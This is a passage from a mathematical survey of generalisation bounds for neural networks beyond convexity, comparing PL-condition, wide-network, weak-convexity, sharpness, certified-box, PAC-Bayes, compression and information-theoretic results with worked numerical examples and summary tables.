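The gradient of $F_-$ is zero at $v$, so the gradient of $F$ there has length at most $L/n$, and the PL condition bounds the first bracket by $L^2/(2\mu n^2)$. The same argument bounds the second bracket by $L^2/(2\mu(n-1)^2)$. The total is at most $L^2/(\mu(n-1))$, whichever minima training reaches.

Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, proved a bound twice as large, with an extra term for training that stops short of a minimum. With $n = 50{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, the bound is 0.004, the same as under strong convexity, but it covers only the loss on the removed example. Their bound on uniform stability needs a further assumption about which minima training reaches. They call this assumption "extremely strict", and it generally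 fails when there are infinitely many minima. Their guarantee for a single training set is also much weaker, allowing a generalisation gap of 0.69 at 95 per cent probability with the same constants and a loss between 0 and 1.

Lei and Ying (2021), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Learning with Gradient-Dominated Objective Functions*, removed the bounded-gradient assumption and kept smoothness. A nonnegative $\beta$-smooth loss satisfies $\|\nabla f\|^2 \le 2\beta f$, since otherwise a step of size $1/\beta$ would take it below zero. The loss itself can therefore take the place of $L$. If $\beta \le n\mu/4$, the expected loss on new data exceeds the expected value of $F^*$ by at most

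$$\frac{16\beta}{n\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[F^*] + \frac{\beta}{2\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\,[F(A(S)) - F^*].$$

The second term shrinks as training proceeds, so Lei and Ying conclude that overfitting never happens under these conditions. In their experiment, the test error of a generalised linear model was still falling after 100 passes over the data. That model has a single layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep networks.

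The bound is useful when there are more training examples than the model can fit. In the earlier example, the two-weight network trains on 100 examples, half with target 1 and half with target 2, and the lowest training loss is 0.125. Near the minimum with $a = b$, $\mu$ is about 3 and $\beta$ about 3.5, which gives a bound of 0.023. If new examples have either target with equal probability, the true difference is 0.0025. The objective is not convex around this minimum, so theorems that assume strong convexity do not cover it.

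For a network that fits its training data exactly, the condition $\beta \le n\mu/4$ usually fails. Suppose the network has one output $\phi_i$ per example and is trained with the squared error. The tangent kernel $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $\nabla\phi_i \cdot \nabla\phi_j$. Liu and colleagues showed that the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ determines the PL constant, which is $\lambda_{\min}(K)/n$ when the loss is averaged over $n$ examples.

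If $K$ is invertible, its smallest eigenvalue is at most the average of its diagonal entries $\|\nabla\phi_i\|^2$. At a perfect fit, each of these entries is the largest curvature of the loss on one example, so none exceeds $\beta$. So $\mu \le \beta/n$, and $\beta$ is at least four times the largest value that Lei and Ying's theorem allows.

The same calculation makes the bound of Charles and Papailiopoulos vacuous in this setting. Suppose the output gradients all have about the same length, and the model trained without $z$ makes an error $r$ on $z$. Its loss on $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}r^2$, but the bound is at least $2r^2$. So for networks that fit their data exactly, the PL condition can explain why training succeeds, but combining it with these theorems doesn't explain why the networks generalise. Networks that memorise random labels support the same conclusion, because they have a large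 generalisation gap that Lei and Ying's theorem would rule out if its conditions held.

### Do real networks satisfy the PL condition?

Proofs of the PL condition cover special cases. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove it almost everywhere for one-layer networks with leaky ReLU activations, whose slope is never zero, provided the data matrix has full rank. For deep networks without activation functions, they prove it wherever no weight matrix shrinks any vector to less than $\tau$ times its length. With $\ell$ layers, the PL constant is proportional to $\ell\tau^{2\ell - 2}$, which is $10^{-17}$ for ten layers and $\tau = 0.1$.

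*Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues, 2024) measured the condition while training a three-layer LSTM, a recurrent language model, on two standard text collections. With the final weights used in place of the minimum, any valid $\mu$ would have to be of order $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$. At $\mu = 10^{-7}$ and a step size of 1, the convergence guarantee gives a tenfold reduction in $F - F^*$ only after 23 million steps. The stability bound with $L = 1$ falls below 1 only with more than 20 million examples. Real training was much faster, so the condition describes these runs poorly even if some tiny $\mu$ satisfies it.

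They propose a weaker condition on each example's loss $f_i$, which has two constants $p > q > 0$. If $w^*$ is the nearest minimum of the training objective and $f_i^*$ is the lowest possible loss on example $i$, the condition is

$$\langle \nabla f_i(w),\, w - w^* \rangle \ge p\,\big(f_i(w) - f_i(w^*)\big) - q\,\big(f_i(w) - f_i^*\big).$$

This assumption allows saddle points and local minima. Islamov and colleagues prove that it holds on any bounded region containing the minima for a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss and a penalty on the weights. They also found constants for which it held along the training paths of image classifiers, a translation model and language models with up to 160 million weights.

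The condition is easy to satisfy partly because it asks for little. We can rewrite its right-hand side as

$$(p - q)\,\big(f_i(w) - f_i(w^*)\big) - q\,\big(f_i(w^*) - f_i^*\big).$$

If the best weights overall don't fit example $i$ perfectly, a large enough $q$ makes this as negative as necessary on a bounded region. But a larger $q$ also increases an error in the convergence theorem that never vanishes, equal to $2q/(p-q)$ times the average of $f_i(w^*) - f_i^*$. Islamov and colleagues accepted pairs with $p - q$ as small as 0.1, which makes the multiplier 20 when $q = 1$. The theorem covers only the training loss, so it does not bound the generalisation gap.

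### Networks so wide that they are almost linear

A network's output becomes nearly linear in its weights as its layers become very wide. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, traced this to the second derivatives of the output. Their simplest case has $k$ hidden units, fixed output weights $v_i = \pm 1$ and a single number $x$ as input:

$$\phi(w; x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\sigma(w_i x).$$

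Each unit depends only on its own weight, so the Hessian of the output is diagonal, with entries $v_i\,\sigma''(w_i x)\,x^2/\sqrt{k}$. Its largest eigenvalue shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, but the gradient's squared length is an average over the $k$ units and stays about the same size at any width.

With the tanh activation, $|\sigma''|$ is at most 0.77. At a width of 10,000 and input 1, moving the weights a distance of 1 changes the gradient by at most 0.0077. Training moves the weights a distance of about this order at any width, because the required change in output and the length of the gradient don't depend on width. At width $k$, each individual weight moves only about $1/\sqrt{k}$.

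If the output is linear in the weights, the squared error is convex, its Hessian is constant, and the convex stability bound for SGD applies. But the bound, $2L^2\sum_t\eta_t/n$, grows with training time $\sum_t\eta_t$. The error in an eigenvector direction of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at rate $\lambda/n$, so fitting it takes about $n/\lambda$ units of training time. Substituting this time into the bound cancels $n$ and leaves $2L^2/\lambda$. The guarantee therefore improves with more data only if the targets lie mostly along directions whose eigenvalues grow with $n$. This condition at least distinguishes real labels from random ones, because random labels also spread over the directions with small eigenvalues.

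Near-linearity depends on the architecture as well as on width. Liu and colleagues show that it is lost if the output layer applies a non-linear function, or if one hidden layer is narrow. Gradient descent can still train such networks, since the PL condition may hold without near-linearity.

Theorems for this regime need extremely wide networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) proves a result for two-layer networks in the proof-checking language Lean, but the theorem needs $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ neurons even on the paper's own small test problems. Islamov and colleagues put the weakest known requirement at a width of about $n^{3/2}$ for $n$ training examples, which means billions of weights for the 60,000 images of MNIST.

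Measurements show that practical networks aren't nearly linear, although a network could be at smaller widths than the proofs require. With the squared error, the Hessian of a linear model never changes, whereas Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness rise throughout training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* measured how much the tangent kernel changed during training, relative to its initial size. The change peaked at 4.8 times that size and settled at 2.4 times, when near-linearity would keep it close to zero. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether wide architectures show the practical benefits that the theory predicts, such as faster optimisation and reliable uncertainty estimates, and found that the theory didn't predict the networks' behaviour in several domains.

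### A little negative curvature

The objective of a network that is far from linear may still have only slight negative curvature. An objective is weakly convex with constant $\nu$ if no eigenvalue of its Hessian is below $-\nu$, or equivalently if adding $\frac{\nu}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes it convex. Every $\beta$-smooth function is weakly convex with $\nu = \beta$, so the condition helps only when $\nu$ is much smaller than $\beta$.

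If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $-\nu$, the expansion factor falls from $1 + \eta\beta$ to $1 + \eta\nu$, provided the step size is at most $2/\beta$. Over a whole run, the distance between two sets of weights grows by at most a factor of $\exp(\nu\sum_t\eta_t)$. This growth is harmless as long as $\nu\sum_t\eta_t$ is at most about 1.

Shallow networks can meet this requirement. For the tanh network above, negative curvature comes only from the error on each example multiplied by the Hessian of the output. If errors are at most 1 and inputs have length at most 1, $\nu$ is at most $0.77/\sqrt{k}$. By this rough estimate, a training time of 100 requires about 5,900 hidden units, and a training time of 1,000 requires about 590,000. The required width depends on the training time rather than on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel.

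Richards and Kuzborskij used this property in 2021 to prove stability bounds for gradient descent on shallow networks without assuming near-linearity or the PL condition. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) develops the approach. After $t$ steps, it bounds the expected generalisation gap by

$$\left(\frac{4e^2\eta^2\beta^2 t}{n^2} + \frac{4e\eta\beta}{n}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\mathbb{E}\,[F(w_j)].$$

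This bound uses the sum of training losses in place of the gradient limit $L$. With $n = 50{,}000$, $\eta\beta = 1$, 1,000 steps and an average training loss of 0.1, it is 0.023. A network that takes longer to fit random labels gets a larger bound, so the bound, unlike uniform stability, depends on the labels.

This result is hard to extend to deep networks because their measured negative curvature is too large. A run of 100,000 steps of size 0.1 lasts 10,000 units of training time, so $\nu$ would have to be about 0.0001 or less. The negative eigenvalues visible in Ghorbani and colleagues' ImageNet spectrum are well above 0.003 in magnitude, which allows growth by a factor of more than $e^{30}$. This is a worst case, because the directions of negative curvature keep changing, but the proof can't account for this. The condition $\eta \le 2/\beta$ also generally fails at the edge of stability.

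### Convex losses with kinks

The opposite approach is to keep convexity and drop smoothness. Two runs can then move apart even when they use the same example. With the loss $|w|$ and step size 0.1, for instance, one step takes runs at 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

The damage is limited, however. For two runs at $u$ and $v$ that step on the same convex loss with gradients $g_u$ and $g_v$,

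$$\|u - v - \eta(g_u - g_v)\|^2 = \|u - v\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_u - g_v,\, u - v\rangle + \eta^2\|g_u - g_v\|^2.$$

Convexity makes the inner product nonnegative, and the last term is at most $4\eta^2L^2$. The squared distance therefore grows by at most a fixed amount per step, and after $T$ shared steps the distance is at most $2\eta L\sqrt{T}$. Including the steps on the differing example gives

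$$\varepsilon \le 2L^2\eta\sqrt{T} + \frac{4L^2\eta T}{n}.$$

Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar proved bounds of this order in 2020, and also constructed losses that show that the $\sqrt{T}$ term is unavoidable.

The first term comes from the kinks in the loss, and it doesn't shrink with more data. With $n = 50{,}000$, $T = 500{,}000$ and $L = 1$, the whole bound is about $1{,}450\,\eta$, compared with $20\,\eta$ for a smooth convex loss. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the step size must be below 0.00007, rather than 0.005 for the smooth loss.

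This result covers support vector machines and networks in which only the last layer is trained, with a convex loss. It doesn't cover training a whole ReLU network, because the loss isn't convex.

### Momentum, Gauss–Newton and predictions

Practical optimisers add momentum, which Hardt and colleagues suspected of making training less stable. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, bounded the effect for smooth convex losses. With momentum parameter $m$ and step size $\eta$, the expected squared distance between two runs after $t$ steps, averaged over which example differs, is at most

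$$\left(\frac{2(1+m)^2}{(1-m)^3} + \frac{t}{(1-m)^2\,n}\right)\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\,[F(w_j)].$$

The distance therefore grows by a factor of order $(1-m)^{-3/2}$, or about 32 at the common setting $m = 0.9$. Much of this increase comes from momentum moving the weights about ten times as far for the same step size. If we divide the step size by ten, the formula gives a distance at most six times that of plain SGD for the same training losses.

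Attia and Koren had earlier shown that full-batch gradient descent with Nesterov momentum can be exponentially unstable on a smooth convex loss. Lei and colleagues explain that this result concerns uniform stability, whereas their own concerns a form of on-average stability.

Even for convex losses, their theorem excludes ordinary step sizes. With momentum $m = 0.9$, it requires a step size $\eta \le 0.0025/\beta$, while momentum on a quadratic stays stable up to $3.8/\beta$, about 1,500 times larger.

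Gauss–Newton training rescales each step by the inverse of a damped Gauss–Newton matrix. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) proved that this method is uniformly stable on deep networks with smooth activations, so the result covers non-convex objectives. More damping makes training more stable but slower.

The proof needs the weights to stay in a ball around their starting point and the tangent kernel to stay invertible there, which can require a width of order $n^2\log n$. For 50,000 examples, that is about 27 billion units. One term in the bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the width. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 after 1,000 steps with single-example batches takes $10^{10}$ units. The result replaces convexity with near-linearity, which practical networks don't have.

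*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* follows predictions instead of weights and allows the kernel to change. It requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, but not in the weights. For squared error and training with infinitely small steps, it proves that the change in test predictions is an exact linear function of the change in training predictions. In an experiment where the kernel changed severalfold, this function predicted the test changes with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165.

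Computing the linear function requires the gradients on the training and test inputs throughout the run, so it can describe a finished run but can't bound the generalisation gap in advance. To explain why training fits little of the label noise that could affect test predictions, the theory also needs a stability assumption, that replacing training examples barely changes certain projected gradients.

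### Which of the four assumptions remain?

Only the non-smooth and momentum results require a convex objective. The table shows what each replacement keeps.

| Replacement | Bounded gradients | Smoothness | In place of strong convexity | Lipschitz Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL, Charles and Papailiopoulos | Kept | Dropped | PL condition | Dropped |
| PL, Lei and Ying | Dropped | Kept | PL condition | Dropped |
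| Two-constant condition, Islamov and colleagues (training loss only) | Dropped | Kept | Condition with $p$ and $q$ | Dropped |
| Very wide networks | Kept near the start | Kept near the start | Output nearly linear in the weights | Strengthened: Hessian nearly constant |
| Weak convexity, shallow networks | Dropped | Kept | Small negative curvature | Dropped |
| Convex losses with kinks | Kept | Dropped | Convexity | Dropped |
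| Momentum, Lei and colleagues | Dropped | Kept | Convexity | Dropped |
| Gauss–Newton, Cayci | Kept near the start | Kept near the start | Invertible kernel and great width | Dropped |
| Predictions, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* | Dropped | Kept along the path, for the network's outputs | Loss convex in the outputs | Dropped |

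## Can generalisation be bounded without assumptions about the shape of the loss?

The conditions in the previous section still restrict the loss over some region of weight space. Other bounds depend on properties of a particular training run, such as the set of weights SGD visits, the sharpness where training stops, the weights that training on altered data could have produced, or the information the trained model contains about its data. These bounds don't assume convexity, but some still make other assumptions about the loss.

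### The set that SGD settles on

SGD with a constant step size usually never settles, because each new batch pushes the weights in a different direction. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the largest generalisation gap over a whole set of weights, called the random attractor. For a fixed sequence of batches, this is the set that runs would have approached by now if they had started from every point of a bounded region in the distant past. If every step pulled the runs together, the attractor would be a single point. When steps stretch distances in some directions and shrink them in others, it is typically a fractal, whose dimension need not be a whole number.

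To compute the dimension, start with $|1 - \eta a|$, the factor by which one step multiplies distances along a direction of curvature $a$. The logarithm of this factor is positive if the step stretches the direction and negative if it shrinks it. Sort the logarithms from largest to smallest, take the largest value of each over the attractor, and average over batches to get $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ Then add them up in order until the running total would turn negative. If that happens after $j$ terms, the sharpness dimension is

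$$D = j + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

Suppose a network has three weights, with curvatures 21, 5 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The factors are 1.1, 0.5 and 0.95, so the sorted logarithms are 0.095, −0.051 and −0.693. The running total is 0.095, then 0.044, then −0.649, which gives $D = 2 + 0.044/0.693 = 2.06$.

Let $B$ be the largest possible loss and $L$ the limit on its gradient. With probability at least $1 - \zeta - \gamma$, for every small enough $\delta$, the gap anywhere on the attractor is at most

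$$2L\delta + 2B\sqrt{\frac{4D\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{I + \ln(1/\zeta)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{CB^2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$I$ measures how much the attractor reveals about the training data, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The proof covers the attractor with balls of radius $\delta$, whose number grows roughly as $\delta^{-D}$, and bounds the generalisation gap at one point in each ball. It uses bounded gradients to extend each bound to the rest of the ball, so the theorem keeps the first of the four standard assumptions.

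The theorem also requires the training step to be twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. The attractor must be unique and bounded, and volumes must grow at nearly the same rate all over it. Tuci and colleagues say that training at the edge of stability makes $D$ smaller than the number of weights, but the theorem assumes that the running total turns negative before the last weight. Nobody has a practical way to compute $I$ for a large network. A second version of the theorem replaces $I$ with an assumption about how stable the attractor is when the data change.

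Flat directions also increase $D$, because each has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and so adds a full dimension. At a perfect fit, Cohen and colleagues' fully connected network would have more than 600,000 flat directions, and $D$ would be at least that large. With $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term alone would then be about 94. Weight decay makes flat directions shrink slightly, but with a decay of 0.0005 and a step size of 0.01, it takes about 19,000 of them to offset one direction that stretches by a factor of 1.1. Even if $D$ were only 19,000, the term would be about 17, and the bound would still be vacuous.

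Tuci and colleagues test whether $D$ ranks trained networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, but they don't report values of the bound. They use Kendall's correlation, which compares the number of pairs of networks in the same order with the number in the opposite order. For a ReLU network with 12,960 weights, trained on MNIST with 25 combinations of step size and batch size, $D$ had the strongest correlation of the measures they compared, while the largest stretching rate $\lambda_1$ had a weak negative one. In a network with 278,800 weights, $D$ again did best over the whole grid, but the measures performed about equally when only the step size or only the batch size varied.

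They also trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on WikiText-2. Estimates of $D$ correlated positively with the gap most consistently across SGD, momentum and AdamW, whereas ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation under AdamW. The Hessian spectrum therefore seems to contain information about generalisation that its largest eigenvalue doesn't. But the theory doesn't yet cover AdamW, and a bound can rank models well even when all its values are vacuous.

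### Generalisation from limited sharpness

Gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and a line of work on two-layer ReLU networks uses this limit as the source of generalisation. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, consider every network

$$\phi(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(0,\ u_k\cdot x - b_k) + c$$

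whose sharpness under the squared error is at most $2/\eta$, however training found it. They show that

$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\|u_k\|\,g_k \le \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{1}{2} + (R + 1)\sqrt{2F},$$

where $R$ is the length of the longest input and $F$ is the training loss. The factor $g_k$ depends on the data. It is tiny if hidden unit $k$ is active on very few training inputs, or on nearly all of them.

A unit with large weights that is active on half the data affects many outputs, which makes the loss sharp. A unit that is active on one example in a thousand adds little to the average curvature, so its weights can be very large even when the loss is flat. In the resulting pattern, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering, many units with large weights each respond to a few inputs, so the network can fit noise.

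For inputs spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, the generalisation gap provably shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. In the worst case it shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. Even at this faster rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data when $d = 10$, and about $10^{15}$ times as much when $d = 100$. Networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, don't have this problem. In one experiment, training with a large step size gave an error of 1.105, and adding a penalty on the weights reduced it to 0.055.

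Real images have hundreds of dimensions, so this result seems too pessimistic. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, attribute the difference to the geometry of the data. A hidden unit can single out a training point only if a plane can cut that point off from most of the others. They measure how hard a point is to cut off using its half-space depth, the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it. A unit whose boundary passes through a deep region has a substantial share of the data on each side, so $g_k$ is not small and the sharpness limit restricts its weights. Their bound is the sum of a term for the deep region and the probability that an input falls outside it.

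If all inputs lie on a sphere, a plane can cut off any one of them. For any $n$ distinct inputs on the unit sphere, with labels of size at most $M$, a network with at most $n$ hidden units fits every label and has a sharpness of at most

$$1 + \frac{M^2 + 2}{n}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $M = 1$, the sharpness limit is 1.003, so gradient descent is stable there at step sizes up to about 1.99. This also holds for random labels, so limited sharpness alone does not guarantee generalisation on such data.

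If the inputs instead lie on a few $m$-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$. For inputs on lines ($m = 1$), halving this bound takes 64 times as much data, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space, though that dimension may affect the bound's unspecified constant.

Experiments agree with both results. With 50-dimensional inputs and label noise of variance 1, a network trained on inputs from a sphere ended with a squared error of 1.02 against the noise-free target, so it had memorised the noise. A network trained the same way on inputs from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Most units in the first network were active on less than 10 per cent of the data, while many in the second were active on 10 to 40 per cent. A network trained on 30,000 MNIST images also fitted little of the noise for tens of thousands of steps, whereas one trained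 on random Gaussian inputs fitted it quickly.

These theorems assume a two-layer network and the squared error, but not bounded gradients, smoothness or convexity. One can measure the sharpness at the end of training, but the constants are unspecified, so the theorems give a rate but no numerical bound for a particular network.

The restriction to the squared error matters. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. They take $n$ equally spaced inputs on a line with arbitrary labels, and construct a network whose output at every input has the correct sign and size $s$. Its sharpness is at most a constant times

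$$(n^2 s + 1)\,e^{-s}.$$

For $n = 100$ this expression is 4.5 at $s = 10$ and 0.0004 at $s = 20$. A network that memorises noise can therefore be arbitrarily flat if it is confident enough. Under the squared error, by contrast, every network that fits noisy one-dimensional data exactly is sharp. Qiao and Wang recover guarantees for the logistic loss by also limiting the size of the weights, or by considering only the range between inputs where predictions stay uncertain. Since most classifiers and language models train with cross-entropy, limited sharpness alone can't explain why they generalise.

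### Certified reachable sets

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker return to stability, but replace its constants with a computation that follows the actual training procedure. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each step, they compute limits on the gradient that hold for any weights within the current limits and any replacement of up to $k$ training examples, then update the weight limits. The final limits form a box that contains the weights produced by training, with the same random choices, on any dataset that differs from $S$ in at most $k$ examples. Passing a test example through the network with its weights anywhere in this box gives limits on the loss, and the difference between these limits bounds how much the replacements can change the loss on that example.

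This certifies stability only near the observed dataset, while the expected gap is an average over all training sets. To connect the two, they use a device from differential privacy. Let $\varepsilon(S^*)$ be the sensitivity of training to one replacement in the dataset $S^*$, and let $d(S, S^*)$ count the examples in which $S$ and $S^*$ differ. For a chosen rate $r > 0$, define

$$B_r(S) = \max_{S^*}\ \varepsilon(S^*)\,e^{-r\,d(S, S^*)}.$$

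With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{generalisation gap}] \le B_r(S)\,\exp\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{n r^2}{8}\right).$$

With the default values $r = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the exponential factor is 3.9 for any $n$. With 500 examples, the discount $e^{-r\,d}$ cancels this factor only for datasets that differ from the observed one in $d \geq 30$ or so examples. The box must therefore give useful limits for every dataset within about 30 replacements of the observed one, not just for those one replacement away.

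Beyond that distance, the method can use the range of the loss over a box that covers all possible datasets, as long as this range is finite. Every experiment used gradient clipping, which helps keep the range finite. With a step size of 0.05, a clipping threshold of 0.1 and 200 steps, no weight can move by more than 1, whatever the data. The theorem makes no assumption about the loss, but clipping changes the algorithm, as it does in private training. Smaller thresholds gave tighter bounds.

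Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested small classifiers, typically with 16 hidden units, on four kinds of data:

- the half-moons toy dataset;
- MNIST digits, reduced to 50 numbers each, which the network sorted into odd and even;
- photographs from ten ImageNet classes, which it sorted into animals and other things;
- tweets, in which it detected hate speech.

In the image and tweet experiments, a small classifier was trained on only 500 examples, with inputs from a frozen ResNet-18 or a frozen language model such as Gemma-4-E2B. The certificate therefore covers the training of the small classifier but not of the large network. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other guaranteed bounds. On half-moons they were competitive with bounds from estimated constants, which have no guarantee. Certifying 100 values of $k$ took between two and four seconds.

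The bounds grew looser as the classifier on ResNet-18 features went from one hidden layer to five, because a box ignores how the weights depend on one another. In the two-weight network, every point on the curve $ab = 1$ between $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ gives an output of 1. The smallest box around this piece of curve allows any $a$ from 1 to 2 and any $b$ from 0.5 to 1, so its outputs range from 0.5 to 2. Each extra layer multiplies in another interval. If five weights in a chain each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.61. The loose limits also feed into the next gradient computation and widen the box again, so longer training also loosens the bounds. Larger batches help, and exact methods avoid the problem but need far more computation.

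The theorem also bounds only the expected gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's bound on the gap of one particular model is much looser. With 500 examples, it is at least 56 times the widest interval that the loss on any one example can span over the box for all possible datasets.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s and apply to a random choice of weights. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses a second distribution $Q$, usually centred on the trained weights. If the loss lies in $[0, 1]$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the generalisation gap, averaged over $Q$, is at most

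$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The loss can have any shape, but its shape affects how small one can make the bound. Suppose $P$ adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the initial weights and $Q$ adds the same noise to the trained weights, a distance of 10 away. The divergence is then $100/(2\sigma^2)$. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.22 for $\sigma = 0.1$ but 2.2, which is vacuous, for $\sigma = 0.01$.

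More noise in the weights tightens the bound on the generalisation gap but raises the training loss by about $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Flat directions break the proofs based on strong convexity, but they help here because noise along them barely changes the loss.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of large language models are often vacuous because the models have so many parameters, and studies the choice of a prompt instead. This approach still needs a good prior. With 100 examples, a 20-token prompt and a prior that treats all 50,000 possible tokens as equally likely, the formula above gives 1.05. A prior that encodes the chosen prompt in 3 bits per token lowers the bound to 0.49.

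### Compression bounds

A model with a short description cannot have memorised much. If a code fixed in advance describes the trained model in $K$ bits, the PAC-Bayes formula holds with $K\ln 2$ in place of the divergence. Storing 656,000 weights at 32 bits each takes 21 million bits, which gives a bound of 12 with 50,000 examples. A compressed copy of 10,000 bits gives 0.26, but this guarantee covers only the copy. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) extends guarantees from a simpler model to the original by bounding how much the two disagree.

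Compression can also raise the training error. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which covers language models that grade other models' outputs, shows that compression can worsen the guarantee only in this way, provided that it doesn't increase the model's measured complexity.

Compressing the data can also give a bound, when the learned model depends on only some of the training examples. A support vector machine, for example, depends only on the examples nearest to its decision boundary. In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) study methods whose selection does not change when the unselected examples are discarded. They prove that the best existing bound for such methods is tight, so improving on it would need further assumptions.

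For language models, the usual test of whether a bound is vacuous is the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of features that a model uses from a dictionary of about 16,000 to 25,000, instead of by its number of weights. It reports these values, in bits per token:

| Model | Calibration sample | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
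|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Three of the four bounds are non-vacuous, but with the larger sample they are still about twice the measured loss. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 29,000 tokens, and GPT-2's full vocabulary has about 50,000. Other methods may give tighter bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends bounds of this kind to training in which a program can check the model's answers.

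### Information-theoretic bounds

Information-theoretic bounds limit the gap by how much the trained weights $W$ reveal about the training set $S$. If the loss lies in $[0, 1]$, the expected gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(W; S)}{2n}},$$

where $I(W; S)$ is the mutual information, in units of $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ bits. If the weights reveal 1,000 units about 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.1. For plain SGD the mutual information can be infinite, because the weights are exact real numbers and can encode the dataset in their digits. Adding noise at every step makes it finite but changes the training.

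*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) builds on an approach that adds noise only in the proof, by comparing the real run with an imaginary copy that takes the same steps plus Gaussian noise. The bound depends on how much the batch gradients differ from the gradient of the expected loss, and on how much the noise would change that gradient and the final loss. More noise hides the training data better but makes those changes larger. Earlier versions fixed the noise before training, while Partohaghighi lets it depend on earlier steps of the run, which adds a term to the bound in the general case.

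The curvature of the loss near the path therefore matters again, and the simplest way to control the effect on the final loss is to assume smoothness. Computing the bound also requires estimating the gradient of the expected loss, which is unknown.

### What the bounds require

The table compares the bounds by what they assume, what one has to compute and whether they give a useful number.

| Bound | Assumptions that remain | What one must compute | Below the vacuous level? |
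|---|---|---|---|
| Random attractor | Bounded loss and gradients, a twice-differentiable training step, a unique bounded attractor | The whole Hessian spectrum and an information term | No values reported |
| Limited sharpness | Two-layer ReLU network, squared error, suitable data geometry | Sharpness at the final weights | No values, because the constants are unspecified |
| Certified reachable sets | A bounded set of reachable weights, in practice through clipping | Limits on every weight throughout training | Far tighter than other guaranteed bounds, but only for small classifiers |
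| PAC-Bayes | Bounded loss, a prior fixed in advance | The divergence from the prior and the training loss under noise | Possible, for randomised weights |
| Compression | Bounded loss, a code fixed in advance | The length of the description | Possible for compressed models |
| Information-theoretic | Loss with light tails | Mutual information, or gradient and loss changes under virtual noise | No values for large models |

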